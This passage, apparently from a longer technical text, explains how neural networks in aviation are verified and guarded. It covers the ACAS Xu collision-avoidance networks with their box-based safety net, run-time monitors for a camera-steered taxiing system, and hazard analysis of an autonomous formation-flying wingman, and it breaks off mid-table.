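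ACAS Xu is the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for uncrewed aircraft. Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, calls it the simplest situation for certifying machine learning, because its neural network imitates look-up tables that already give the right answers. The network that finds a refuelling drogue has no such table to imitate.

### Seven inputs, five advisories

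ACAS Xu can order turns or changes in altitude. Neural network research on the system mostly concerns the turns, which depend on seven inputs. The ranges below come from a widely studied set of networks.

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft (the intruder) | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to own heading | ±180° |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to own heading | ±180° |
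| Own speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Time until the two are at the same height | 0 to 100 s |
| Previous advisory | One of five |

Once a second, the system issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5° per second, or a strong turn left or right at 3° per second.

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that the table's designers modelled an encounter as a series of decisions with uncertain results. They then computed a score for each advisory in each situation, weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Reduced to a grid of 120 million points, with five scores at each, it still took up more than 2 gigabytes. In flight, the system rounds its measurements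 to the nearest grid point and picks the advisory with the best score.

Modern memory chips can hold 2 gigabytes, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues estimate that older certified hardware could hold a version smaller than about 120 megabytes.

The ACAS X family is still being flight-tested. Military Aerospace's *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* (2026) describes flights that tested the ACAS X algorithm with remote pilots and simulated traffic near airports.

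### From table to network

Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores, reducing storage to 2.4 megabytes. Decision trees, the best alternative they tried, chose the wrong advisory in over 6% of states even at 100 megabytes.

A network can approximate the table's scores closely and still choose a different advisory, because the best two advisories often have nearly equal scores and a small error can reverse their order. Training on ordinary squared error preserved the table's turn advisories only 72 to 74% of the time. Julian and colleagues then added a larger penalty for errors that made the best advisory look worse or the others look better, which raised the figure to 90 to 94%.

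They also simulated millions of encounters with noisy sensors. The network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, and slightly worse on one operational measure. They attribute the improvement to the network's smooth output, which removes the jumps between the table's grid points. So the network isn't always wrong when it disagrees with the table. But its average results can improve even if it fails badly in a few encounters.

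Most later research uses a public set of 45 small networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft are at the same height. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of these networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables in 92 to 99% of the states where the tables' advisory is "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70% of those where it is a turn.

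Some of that gap may come from differences between versions of the tables rather than from compression. Boniol and colleagues' tables have nearly 90 million states for each previous advisory, far more than the grid Julian and colleagues describe, so the public networks may have been trained on an earlier version. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a network performs. Beyond 10,000 feet, about 95% of the advisories are "clear of conflict", so a network that always gave that advisory would score about 95% there.

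### Accepting and rejecting boxes

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, designed a hybrid that keeps the network and adds parts of the table as a safety net. They build it as follows:

1. They cut the input space into boxes, with the table's grid points as corners.
2. For each box, they list the advisories that the table gives at the corners. These are the acceptable outputs.
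3. They try to prove that the network gives only acceptable outputs everywhere in the box, including between the corners.
4. If the proof fails, they put the box on a list and keep the table entries for it.

In flight, a check module finds the box that contains the current measurements. If the box is on the list, the table supplies the advisory; otherwise, the network does.

This reversion is less disruptive than the others so far because the fallback doesn't break off the task or fly the aircraft anywhere. The monitor doesn't need to predict the aircraft's path. Control can pass back and forth every second without harm, provided both sources follow the table. The monitor also reads its inputs directly from the aircraft's sensors, so a network error can't corrupt them, as it could in the refuelling proposal.

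The proof in step 3 takes the most computation. Each public network has 300 internal neurons, and each neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero. For a fixed pattern of active neurons, the network is a linear formula, but there are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that can prove a property of such a network or produce an input that violates it.

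Damour and colleagues first use DeepPoly, a faster tool that calculates outer bounds on the network's outputs over a whole box. If those bounds exclude every unacceptable advisory, the box passes. Otherwise the result is "unknown", because the bounds may be too loose, and the box goes to Reluplex or a similar exact solver.

### A two-variable example

Suppose a simplified system uses only the distance and direction of the intruder, and chooses between "turn" and "clear". The table has grid points at 0, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 feet, and at 0° and 20°. Its entries are "turn" at 4,000 feet or less and "clear" at 6,000 feet or more.

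The network orders a turn if the distance in thousands of feet is less than

3 + |direction − 10°| / 5°

This threshold is 5,000 feet at 0° and at 20° but dips to 3,000 feet at 10°.

| Box (0° to 20°) | Acceptable | Network's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2,000 ft | Turn | Turn everywhere | Accept |
| 2,000 to 4,000 ft | Turn | Turn at all four corners, clear at 3,500 ft and 10° | Reject |
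| 4,000 to 6,000 ft | Turn or clear | Either | Accept |
| 6,000 to 8,000 ft | Clear | Clear everywhere | Accept |

The network matches the table at every grid point, so testing only those points would have passed all four boxes. The proof finds the dip in the second box. In flight, an intruder at 3,500 feet and 10° falls in the rejected box, so the turn command comes from the table.

The third box passes automatically because both outputs are acceptable there. At 4,100 feet and 10°, the network outputs "clear", although the table gives "turn" at the nearest grid points. Damour and colleagues claim that their system's outputs are exactly the same as the table's, but this test guarantees an exact match only in the 87% of their boxes where the table gives a single advisory. In the other 13%, which contain the boundaries between advisories, the network may output any of the advisories found at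 the corners.

### The share verified and its cost

The full problem has about 36.8 million boxes. Damour and colleagues reduced it to 304,000 by fixing the two speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and assuming both aircraft are at the same height. They tested the public networks and two designs of their own, trained on the whole table. They encouraged overfitting, which is normally a fault, because the aim was to copy the table.

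They store each failed box as two corners, which takes 24 bytes, so the size of the list gives the approximate number of failures.

| Networks | List of failed boxes | Boxes that failed | Share verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public set | 974 kB | about 40,600 | 87% |
| New, six layers of 50 neurons | 4.1 kB | about 170 | 99.94% |
| New, narrowing from 128 neurons to 16 | 4.0 kB | about 170 | 99.94% |

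The first new design is the same size and shape as the public networks, so the improvement came from the training or from a better match with the current table.

DeepPoly took about 15 minutes per design and the exact solvers took another 48 to 63 hours. Letting the speeds vary multiplies the number of boxes by 121. Checking them all at the same rate would take eight to ten months on the same equipment, although engineers could divide the boxes among many computers.

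The list would also grow. A box with two more inputs takes 40 bytes. If the same share of boxes failed at every speed, the list would take about 0.8 megabytes for the new networks and nearly 200 megabytes for the public ones, the latter being more than older hardware could hold. These figures exclude the table entries for each box. Boniol and colleagues quote a later estimate of about 65 megabytes for the networks and safety net together, with one input still fixed.

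Damour and colleagues say the fixed speeds are the worst case most of the time, since the advisories are similar when an aircraft flies more slowly. Testing the method at fixed speeds is reasonable, but it isn't a proof for other speeds, and the public networks accept speeds well above 438 feet per second. An authority could clear the hybrid only for the speeds that engineers had checked.

There may be a way to do this with less computation. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) lists input rounding among verification tools. If the software rounds every measurement to a grid point before it runs the network, engineers can test every grid point. Running networks on all 450 million states would take about 12 minutes at the average speed Boniol and colleagues measured on a desktop computer. However, rounding removes the smooth output that seemed to make the network better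 than the table.

### Advisories and scores

The box test checks which advisory the network scores best, but not the scores themselves, which ACAS Xu also needs. Because its sensors are imperfect, it considers several possible states and adds up their scores, weighted by probability. It also combines scores when there is more than one intruder.

Suppose two states are equally likely, and a lower score is better:

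| | Table: left | Table: right | Network: left | Network: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 11 |
| State 2 | 14 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 24 | 32 | 30 | 23 |

The network and the table both score left higher in the first state and right higher in the second. But left has the higher total in the table, and right has the higher total in the network. Every box could therefore pass and the aircraft could still turn the opposite way from the table's choice. A stronger test would also limit the error in the network's scores, but more boxes would probably fail it.

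Sensor errors also affect the check module. If the measured distance is wrong by 1,000 feet, the module may look up the wrong box, and the outputs of both the network and the table will be based on the wrong distance.

### Collisions in a closed loop

A network can also give a sensible advisory at every step and still let the aircraft collide. Katz and colleagues' properties concern single decisions. For example, one requires a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, but it doesn't establish that the aircraft will turn early enough or for long enough.

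If two aircraft are flying head-on at the speeds Damour and colleagues used, and the first strong turn comes when they are 5,000 feet apart, they pass each other about 6 seconds later. By then the turning aircraft has changed heading by about 18° and moved about 400 feet sideways. This is still a near mid-air collision, which means passing within 500 feet at the same height. A strong turn is the right advisory at 5,000 feet, but the system needed to give it sooner.

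Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whole encounters by working backwards from every possible near collision. They calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, kept only the states in which the networks would have issued the advisory that led to the collision, and repeated the step. If a chain reached back beyond 60,760 feet, where the system is inactive, an ordinary encounter could end in a collision.

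To keep the number of states finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings. When the rounded system failed, they used finer rounding until they found collisions that also occurred when using the original networks without rounding. These collisions occurred even though the analysis assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. When they limited the aircraft's own speed to a narrower range, they could prove the rounded system safe.

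This is strong evidence against using the public networks alone. It doesn't show how much of the fault comes from the compression, because Bak and Tran analysed the networks and not the tables. The hybrid would remove the collisions caused by a network departing from the table, but it would reproduce any that the table allows. So an accepted box isn't necessarily part of the recoverable set.

### Errors in the tables and an exact alternative

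Boniol and colleagues found some odd behaviour in the tables themselves. They checked ten properties that Katz and colleagues had proposed for the networks. Six held in every table they applied to, but four failed in at least one. Katz and colleagues had proved the properties only for some of the networks, so a failure elsewhere may mean the property was too broad. A proof that the network matches the table can't settle whether the table or the property is wrong, so someone still has to decide that in each case.

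The check was possible because Boniol and colleagues had compressed the five tables from 4.7 gigabytes to about 12 megabytes without changing the advisory for any state. They converted the tables into binary decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no questions about the digits of the inputs, with identical branches stored only once.

That weakens the original case for a neural network, since 12 megabytes fits easily on older hardware. The diagrams also run faster than the networks on average, although this matters little for a system that decides once a second. But they store only the best advisory, without the scores, so they can't yet handle several intruders. Any aircraft that needs only single-intruder advisories would do better with a diagram, because an exact copy needs no boxes, solver or safety net.

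### A flight test without a table

Collins Aerospace and Boeing flight-tested a different collision-avoidance network and presented the work at the 2022 Digital Avionics Systems Conference. Boeing's network was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results in simulated encounters, so the monitor had no table of correct answers to check it against and had to judge where each plan would take the aircraft.

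Cofer, who works at Collins, describes an arrangement in which one aircraft, BOE8BX, carried the system and another, BOE8BA, played the intruder. The intruder's position came from ADS-B, a radio signal in which aircraft broadcast their own positions. When an alert arrived, the network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a route around the intruder. The monitor predicted the intruder's path and its own aircraft's path under each plan, then used these predictions to choose which plan the aircraft would fly.

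The tests covered various encounter geometries, a moving storm cell, and replanning to extend the period that the monitor could assess. The team also installed an intentionally defective network, which was useful because a good network may rarely give the monitor a reason to intervene. Cofer's slides don't include the number of encounters, the separation distances or the number of switches to the backup, so they are evidence that the arrangement can fly but provide little evidence of its reliability.

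The monitor is only as accurate as its prediction of the intruder's motion. It also appears to rely on the same ADS-B signal as the two planners, so a false position could cause all three to classify a dangerous plan as safe.

Collins also analysed the network with Marabou, a solver for neural networks, and confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction at less than 2,750 metres, but found that it doesn't turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. An authority could use a result like this to draw part of the envelope before flight, excluding oncoming traffic at that distance even if the monitor hadn't yet detected a problem.

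### How far proofs now reach

Engineers can now prove facts about single decisions made by small neural networks with a few numerical inputs. Proving facts about whole flights is much harder, and recent research has tried several ways to make it manageable.

One approach is to prove less in advance. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) starts with a control barrier function that is a neural network. The time needed to check it over the whole state space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and most of those states never occur. The paper's monitor checks only the region the system could reach in the next few moments. If it observes the system every 0.1 seconds and the fallback needs 5 seconds, each check must cover the next 5.2 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds. The paper demonstrates this on a satellite rendezvous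 task. The guarantee depends on a reliable bound on where the system can go, which is difficult to give for an intruder with a human pilot.

Another approach is to repair the controller after a proof fails. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) corrected an ACAS Xu network in chosen regions of its input space. But the harmful decision may come long before the collision, as it did in the head-on example. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) therefore search backwards from a predicted failure to a step where a different action would have avoided it. They change the action only in the affected cells of the input space, then repeat the proof from the earliest step the change could affect.

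This could suit an authority that has already reviewed the rest of the controller, since every other cell keeps its old output. However, the method only works on controllers that divide their inputs into a finite number of cells, and the search can end without an answer. Kresse and colleagues repaired controllers for three small tasks: adaptive cruise control, two-dimensional docking and two-dimensional driving.

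In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer aim for safety over unlimited time by reusing results from control theory. For ACAS Xu, that would mean proving that the network always stays within a set of advisories already known to be safe. This is a stricter requirement than matching a table whose own safety is uncertain.

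## A neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway

The collision-avoidance network has seven numerical inputs, and engineers can compare its advice with a table. A network that steers by camera has far more inputs, and nobody can write down the right answer for every possible picture of a runway, so there is no table to compare it with. The network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, and has about 100 layers and over two million adjustable parameters.

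Collins Aerospace therefore built a demonstrator that puts monitors around such a network. The work was part of Assured Autonomy, a DARPA programme on the safety of systems that learn. The company worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, and used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. The aircraft has to follow the centreline of a runway or taxiway, so its clearance envelope is a strip of pavement. It can also stop, a simple fallback that no aeroplane has in the air.

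### Camera, network and steering

A camera on the wing looks forward along the runway. From each image, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A conventional controller turns these two numbers into a steering angle. *SAVER* (2024) gives an example for a Cessna 208B rolling at 5 m/s:

steering angle = −0.74 · p − 0.44 · θ

where p is the distance from the centreline in metres and θ is the heading error in degrees. If the aircraft is 5 metres to one side and pointing 10° further away, the controller steers 8.1° back towards the line. If the network wrongly reports zero for both, the controller steers straight ahead and the aircraft drifts sideways at almost 0.9 m/s.

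Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet, a Boeing system of this kind, in the X-Plane flight simulator. Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The team simulated over 4,000 runs of 30 seconds, varying the starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. Some runs began up to 8 metres off the line, so the aircraft had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres and then had to stay there. It did so in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway entirely in 9.1%.

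The network caused all of these failures. When the team gave the controller the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates, the aircraft passed every test it had failed. Dim morning light caused errors in the network's estimates, and so did the aircraft's own shadow on clear afternoons. The network also failed between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses and the painted markings disappear.

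### The monitors

A monitor can check a network's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs or the state of the aircraft. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes four monitors for the demonstrator:

| Monitor | What it does | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the aircraft's GPS velocity to estimate its distance from the centreline | First choice |
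| Computer vision | Finds the painted line by detecting edges and patterns | If GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier estimate | If GPS and computer vision are both unavailable |
| Network confidence | Checks whether the camera image resembles the training data | To allow recovery after a slowdown or stop |

The GPS, vision and inertial monitors estimate the aircraft's position without using the network's output. This is an important improvement on the refuelling proposal, where the monitor may have to rely on the network to find the drogue.

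But the position monitors also have weaknesses. A steady sideways error of 0.05 m/s in the GPS velocity adds up to 1.5 metres in 30 seconds. An error of 0.01 m/s² in the inertial sensor adds up to 4.5 metres in the same time. The vision monitor can correct the GPS estimate, but only while the line is visible. At 5 m/s, the aircraft would take 30 seconds to cross the stretch where TaxiNet failed, and the vision monitor could lose the markings there too.

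*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by NASA and Boeing researchers He, Schumann and Yu, adds checks on the outputs of a similar network. Their monitoring program, R2U2, compares the aircraft's signals with a list of rules, typically once or ten times a second. One rule requires the network's distance estimate to stay within a plausible range. Another raises an alarm if a large heading error lasts more than 10 seconds.

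*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) expands the list to 28 rules. For example, the network's outputs shouldn't jump around or stay frozen for long. Short, infrequent violations don't count, because counting them would cause too many false alarms.

Output rules work well against erratic networks but can miss one that is consistently wrong. If the aircraft is 5 metres from the centreline and the network outputs a smoothly varying estimate of half a metre, the estimate looks normal. Waiting for an error to persist also gives the aircraft time to drift. At 5 m/s with a heading error of 10°, it moves 8.7 metres sideways in 10 seconds, nearly six times Boeing's limit.

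### Slowing, stopping and resuming

A component of the demonstrator called the monitor selector continually picks the position estimate with the highest confidence, rather than combining the monitors' estimates by averaging or voting. This keeps the aircraft moving when one sensor fails, but it makes the system depend on each monitor's estimate of its own accuracy. If the GPS position is off by 3 metres but its monitor reports an error of half a metre, the selector may keep using GPS.

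A second component, the contingency manager, selects one of three commands: NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. It bases the choice on the aircraft's current position and where the aircraft would stop if it braked, using data on the runway and the aircraft's braking.

SLOW is useful because it shortens the stopping distance. With the 0.2-second delay and 1 m/s² braking from the earlier example, an aircraft moving at 5 m/s rolls 13.5 metres before it stops, and if it is pointing 10° away from the centreline, it moves 2.3 metres sideways. At half the speed, it rolls 3.6 metres and moves 0.6 metres sideways. Slowing also gives the network more images with which to correct its steering, and gives the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty.

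Stopping carries risk, because a stationary aircraft on a runway is an obstacle to others. Cofer therefore lists reducing unnecessary stops as a safety requirement, alongside staying on the pavement.

The confidence monitor helps the aircraft resume after a temporary intervention. If the network performed poorly on a patch of unfamiliar pavement and the camera now shows a familiar scene, the aircraft may continue. The network can still make mistakes on images that resemble its training data, but if it does, the position monitors can stop the aircraft again.

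### A deliberately defective network

Cofer's team trained a network only on morning images and then ran it at 4 p.m. The network behaved unsafely without the monitors, as the team wanted for the test, but with them the system intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The team also trained a network only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The system again intervened, selecting SLOW or HALT according to the predicted distance from the centreline.

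The defect is realistic, since time of day was one of the main causes of TaxiNet's failures. The demonstration also shows that the monitors can work without information about what is wrong with the network. However, if a network trained at the wrong time of day makes large errors, it is an easy test for a monitor. A few demonstrations can't establish how often the monitors would miss a smaller error, or how often they would stop an aircraft that was steering correctly.

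### Missed alarms and needless stops

An invented example shows how these two kinds of mistake trade off against each other. Suppose a healthy network keeps the aircraft 0.5 metres from the centreline, while a failing one has let it drift to 3 metres. The monitor measures the distance once a second during a three-minute run, for a total of 180 measurements. The measurement errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres.

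| Rule for stopping (illustrative) | Chance of a needless stop in a healthy run | Chance of missing the failure at the first opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| One reading above 1.5 m | 98% | 0.1% |
| One reading above 2.0 m | 22% | 2.3% |
| One reading above 2.5 m | 0.6% | 16% |
| Two readings in a row above 1.5 m | 9% | 0.3% |
| Two readings in a row above 2.0 m | 0.03% | 4.5% |

With a limit of 1.5 metres, a healthy reading has only a 2.3% chance of causing an alarm, but there are so many readings that the aircraft would almost never complete a run without stopping.

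Requiring two readings in a row above 1.5 metres does better on both counts than acting on a single reading above 2 metres. But it takes an extra second, during which an aircraft pointing 10° off course at 5 m/s moves another 0.9 metres sideways. The benefit also shrinks if the errors in the two readings aren't independent, as when a GPS error lasts half a minute and affects both.

Needless stops matter more when real failures are rare. If the network fails in one run out of 1,000, a limit of 2 metres on a single reading would cause over 200 needless stops for each real failure. Operators would soon distrust the system, as pilots would have distrusted Auto GCAS after a false pull-up. Using SLOW as the first response makes a false alarm less disruptive, so the designers can use a more sensitive monitor.

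### Finding the boundary with SYSAI

To set such limits, designers need to know where the network starts to fail. NASA's SYSAI framework (System Analysis using Statistical AI) searches for that boundary in a simulator before a real test. It works as follows:

1. It runs the simulator under some initial conditions and records the result, such as the aircraft's largest distance from the centreline.
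2. It fits a statistical model to the results. The model divides the conditions into regions, uses a simple formula in each and estimates how uncertain its predictions are.
3. It picks new conditions that should improve the model most, concentrating on those near the estimated boundary between safe and unsafe runs.
4. It runs the simulator under those conditions, updates the model and repeats the search.
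5. It describes the boundary as a simple shape, such as an ellipse, that a monitor can check quickly.

Choosing each test based on earlier results saves time. Suppose the aircraft succeeds if it starts close enough to the centreline and fails if it starts beyond some unknown distance under 10 metres. Testing every 10 centimetres would take 100 runs. Testing at 5 metres, then halving the remaining interval after each result, would take seven. He and Schumann report that each run takes about three minutes because the simulator works in real time, so the tests would take 21 minutes instead of five hours. Real boundaries are irregular and involve several conditions at once, so SYSAI needs a statistical model.

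He, Yu and colleagues, in *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, used runs of 1,500 images each. They describe the number of runs SYSAI needs as low. Across the three papers, the researchers varied the following conditions:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Starting position and heading | Starts to the left of the centreline succeeded more often than starts to the right |
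| Time of day | Success was high from about 9 a.m. to 1 p.m., then dropped sharply as the aircraft's shadow appeared |
| Image brightness and contrast | The boundary was curved, and most failed runs veered left onto the grass |
| Dirt on the lens | Most positions were harmless, but dirt near the horizon or the front wheel caused large errors |

The success rate depended heavily on the safety limit. When He and colleagues allowed the aircraft to stray up to 30 feet from the centreline, almost no runs succeeded. With a limit of 40 feet, about half did, and with 50 feet they all did. But 40 feet is 12.2 metres, about eight times Boeing's requirement for TaxiNet. On a runway 100 feet wide, it would leave only 10 feet between the middle of the aircraft and the edge. An authority should set the limit from the width of the pavement and the aircraft's wheels, then see how often the system meets it,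 because raising the limit until more runs pass doesn't make the aircraft safer.

The dirt results support SYSAI more strongly. R2U2 compares a spot's position with SYSAI's map of sensitive areas and raises an alarm only if the risk is high and the spot persists, so the aircraft can keep going with a dead insect in a harmless part of the image. A cautious monitor that shut down the network whenever it detected a spot of a certain size would cause many false alarms.

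He and Schumann also use the map to choose between two networks. The second performs worse overall but is less sensitive to dirt, so the switch selects it when dirt covers certain areas. This may keep the aircraft moving, but the second network is not a fallback with known, deterministic behaviour. The safety of the change depends on SYSAI having mapped both networks correctly. If neither network is suitable, the system uses a conventional fallback, which could be estimating its position from speed and heading, or stopping and contacting a remote operator.

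### What a statistical boundary guarantees

Stanford's AI institute, HAI, distinguishes searching for failures in simulation from trying to prove that none exist. SYSAI's boundary comes from a search, so it is an estimate based on the runs so far, and the model predicts what happens between them.

Random testing can therefore miss a small region of failures. Suppose a fault appears only when each of six conditions is within a particular fifth of its range. That region is one part in 15,625 of the whole space, so 4,000 random runs would have a 77% chance of missing it. Concentrating runs near a known boundary locates that boundary more accurately, but it can leave fewer runs for finding an isolated fault elsewhere.

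If 300 runs, chosen at random from the conditions the aircraft will meet, all succeed, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. At three minutes each, the runs take 15 hours. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million runs, or 17 years on one simulator. SYSAI doesn't choose its runs at random, so they can't be used directly in this calculation. A sensible programme would use SYSAI to find the boundary, then check the result with a separate set of random runs inside it.

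Any such guarantee applies only to the conditions in the simulator. *SAVER*, for example, started the aircraft 5 metres off the centreline and added random noise to each pixel. After 100 metres, the aircraft's chance of being within 1 metre of the centreline was below 90%. This result applies only to that kind of noise, and a shadow changes an image very differently.

Simulator tests can be misleading. Fremont and colleagues noticed that X-Plane seemed to draw rain only when the rain setting was about 25% or higher, so a test at 10% would have been a dry-weather test. The network in NASA's study also learned from X-Plane images, so its success there is weak evidence that it would work with a real camera, given glare, vibration and worn paint. Tyre grip and braking need checking as well. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) considers taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway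 at dusk. At that speed, the aircraft needs 6.6 times the braking distance it needs at 5 m/s, even before allowing for the wet surface.

Retraining also moves the boundary. Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on a wider range of simulated images, and their best general-purpose version met the requirement in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%. It no longer had trouble with shadows, but it still failed at the intersection. The old time-of-day limits would have been stricter than necessary for the new network, but it would still have needed a limit on crossing intersections.

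### Can the monitor be simpler than the network?

Cofer's slides raise the objection to the whole approach that the monitors and the fallback may be no easier to verify than the network they guard. For taxiing, they are easier to verify, with some reservations. The network has to work out a position from 216,000 numbers, while the GPS monitor only adds up velocities and compares the result with a limit, and the fallback only brakes. Engineers can test the monitor and the fallback by traditional methods.

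The monitor is simpler partly because it uses a better source of information for its purpose. GPS can already measure the aircraft's position, but one reason to use a network as well is that steering tolerates less error than monitoring. The monitor has to confirm that the aircraft is safely on the pavement, while the steering has to follow the line closely. This difference in tolerance is much larger on a wide runway than on a narrow taxiway.

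The advantage is smallest when GPS fails. The inertial monitor is simple but soon drifts, so the system depends on computer vision. Conventional vision software has no trained parameters to explain, but it still has to find a painted line in glare, rain and shadow, and testing it under all those conditions is much of what made the network hard to certify. Checking whether an image resembles the training data can also require another trained model. Collins limits the harm by using that check for recovery and relying on the position monitors to keep the aircraft on the runway.

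A set of simple rules can also become complicated enough to contain mistakes. The rules published by He and Schumann allow the system to operate until 2:30 p.m., although they report that its performance drops after 2 p.m. and the earlier papers put the drop at 1 p.m. Another rule is described as switching the system to the first network when that network is already active, but the formula beside the description refers to the second network. Someone still has to check the rules for such mistakes, which a reviewer can do by reading them. That is impossible with two million network parameters.

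Collins addressed this problem by generating the monitor selector and contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that the software matches them. The proof covers how the software chooses a monitor and a command, but it can't show that the GPS error estimate is right or that the brakes will perform as expected on a wet runway.

The answer may be different for other tasks. In *So You Want to Put a Neural Network on an Airplane*, Cofer (2024) still places safety-critical vision systems in the most difficult group and calls for more research on how to test them. His earlier slides list the decision to land or go around as another problem for the programme. An aircraft about to touch down can't stop, and a go-around needs engine power, a clear path ahead and an early enough decision, so the monitor and the fallback would both have to handle much more.

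## Hazard analysis of a neural network that flies formation

A reviewer can find a wrong time limit in a monitor's rules by reading them, as in the taxiing system. Hazards are harder to find when every rule is correct and every component works, but the components together cause an accident. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a way to search for these hazards as well as for broken parts.

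The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines on touchdown, which it detected through sensitive sensors on the legs. These sensors also normally produced a false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software's requirements didn't include this, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. A run-time monitor could cause an accident in the same way, by following its specification and switching control at the wrong moment.

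Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, describe their study as the first to apply STPA to a neural-network controller bounded by run-time assurance. They analysed the system before it was built so that the findings could influence its design.

### The rejoin and the planned test

The network's task is a "rejoin", in which an autonomous wingman starts some distance from a piloted lead aircraft, flies to an assigned position near it and stays there. The planned test, called Have Leash, was hypothetical. The wingman would be either the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, or a Learjet, with a safety pilot on board. Flights would be by day and in good visibility, probably over Edwards Air Force Base in California. The lead could be a real aircraft, a ground simulator with a pilot or a computer simulation. With a simulated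 lead, the team could practise near-collisions without the risk of hitting another aircraft.

The network would learn by reinforcement learning over thousands to millions of simulated steps. Penalties would teach it to respect "soft" limits around the lead:

| Soft limit | Where it applies | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nose-to-tail separation | Within 500 ft horizontally | Wingman's nose at least 50 ft behind the lead's tail |
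| Height | Within 500 ft horizontally | Wingman no higher than the lead |
| Closing speed | 100 to 300 ft | Under 10 ft/s |
| Jet wash | Everywhere | At least 50 ft from the lead's path over the last 60 seconds |

The nose-to-tail separation is

separation = d · cos θ − L₁ − L₂

where d is the horizontal distance between the aircraft's reference points, θ is the wingman's angle from the line straight behind the lead, and L₁ and L₂ are the lengths from those points to the lead's tail and the wingman's nose. If d is 120 feet and both lengths are 25 feet, the separation is 54 feet at 30° but only 35 feet at 45°. The wingman can therefore break the limit by moving sideways, without getting any closer.

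These limits are soft because a brief violation, such as crossing the jet wash quickly, may be harmless, although staying in the jet wash can cause a loss of control. Hobbs and colleagues say their jet-wash zone is oversimplified. At 300 knots the zone is five nautical miles long, but a 10-knot crosswind would carry the disturbed air 50 feet from the recorded path in about three seconds. The error is small in close formation, where the wingman is only about a second behind the lead, but a wingman approaching from further back could hit jet wash outside the zone.

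The system has three layers of protection:

- A filter alters the network's commands as little as possible to maintain a minimum distance from the lead and stay inside the permitted airspace.
- An envelope protection monitor checks quantities such as airspeed, roll rate and angle of attack. If one exceeds its limit, the monitor switches off both the network and the filter and gives control to the safety pilot.
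- The safety pilot watches the soft limits and can take over at any time.

### From losses to requirements

The analysis works backwards from what the team wants to avoid:

1. **Losses.** Hobbs and colleagues list five: death or injury, damage on the ground, damage to an aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure to achieve the mission.
2. **Hazards.** Six conditions could lead to these losses: flying too close to something, losing control, leaving the permitted airspace, manoeuvring too aggressively, losing data and departing from the planned operation. Each has a matching safety constraint, such as "Aircraft shall maintain control."
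3. **Control structure.** A diagram shows who or what can command each part of the system, and what information comes back. It has nine signals among the aircraft and the ground station, and 17 inside the wingman.
4. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to apply it for too long or too short a time.
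5. **Causal scenarios.** They then ask why each unsafe action might happen.
6. **Requirements.** Finally, they write rules to prevent each scenario or limit its effects.

Interviews with people involved in the project also produced 14 scenarios that could cause several hazards, including loss of GPS, a distracted pilot and an attacker taking control. Counting a failed mission as a loss is useful because it makes needless reversions a hazard too.

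### When avoiding a collision triggers the monitor

One unsafe action involves both the filter and the envelope protection monitor:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
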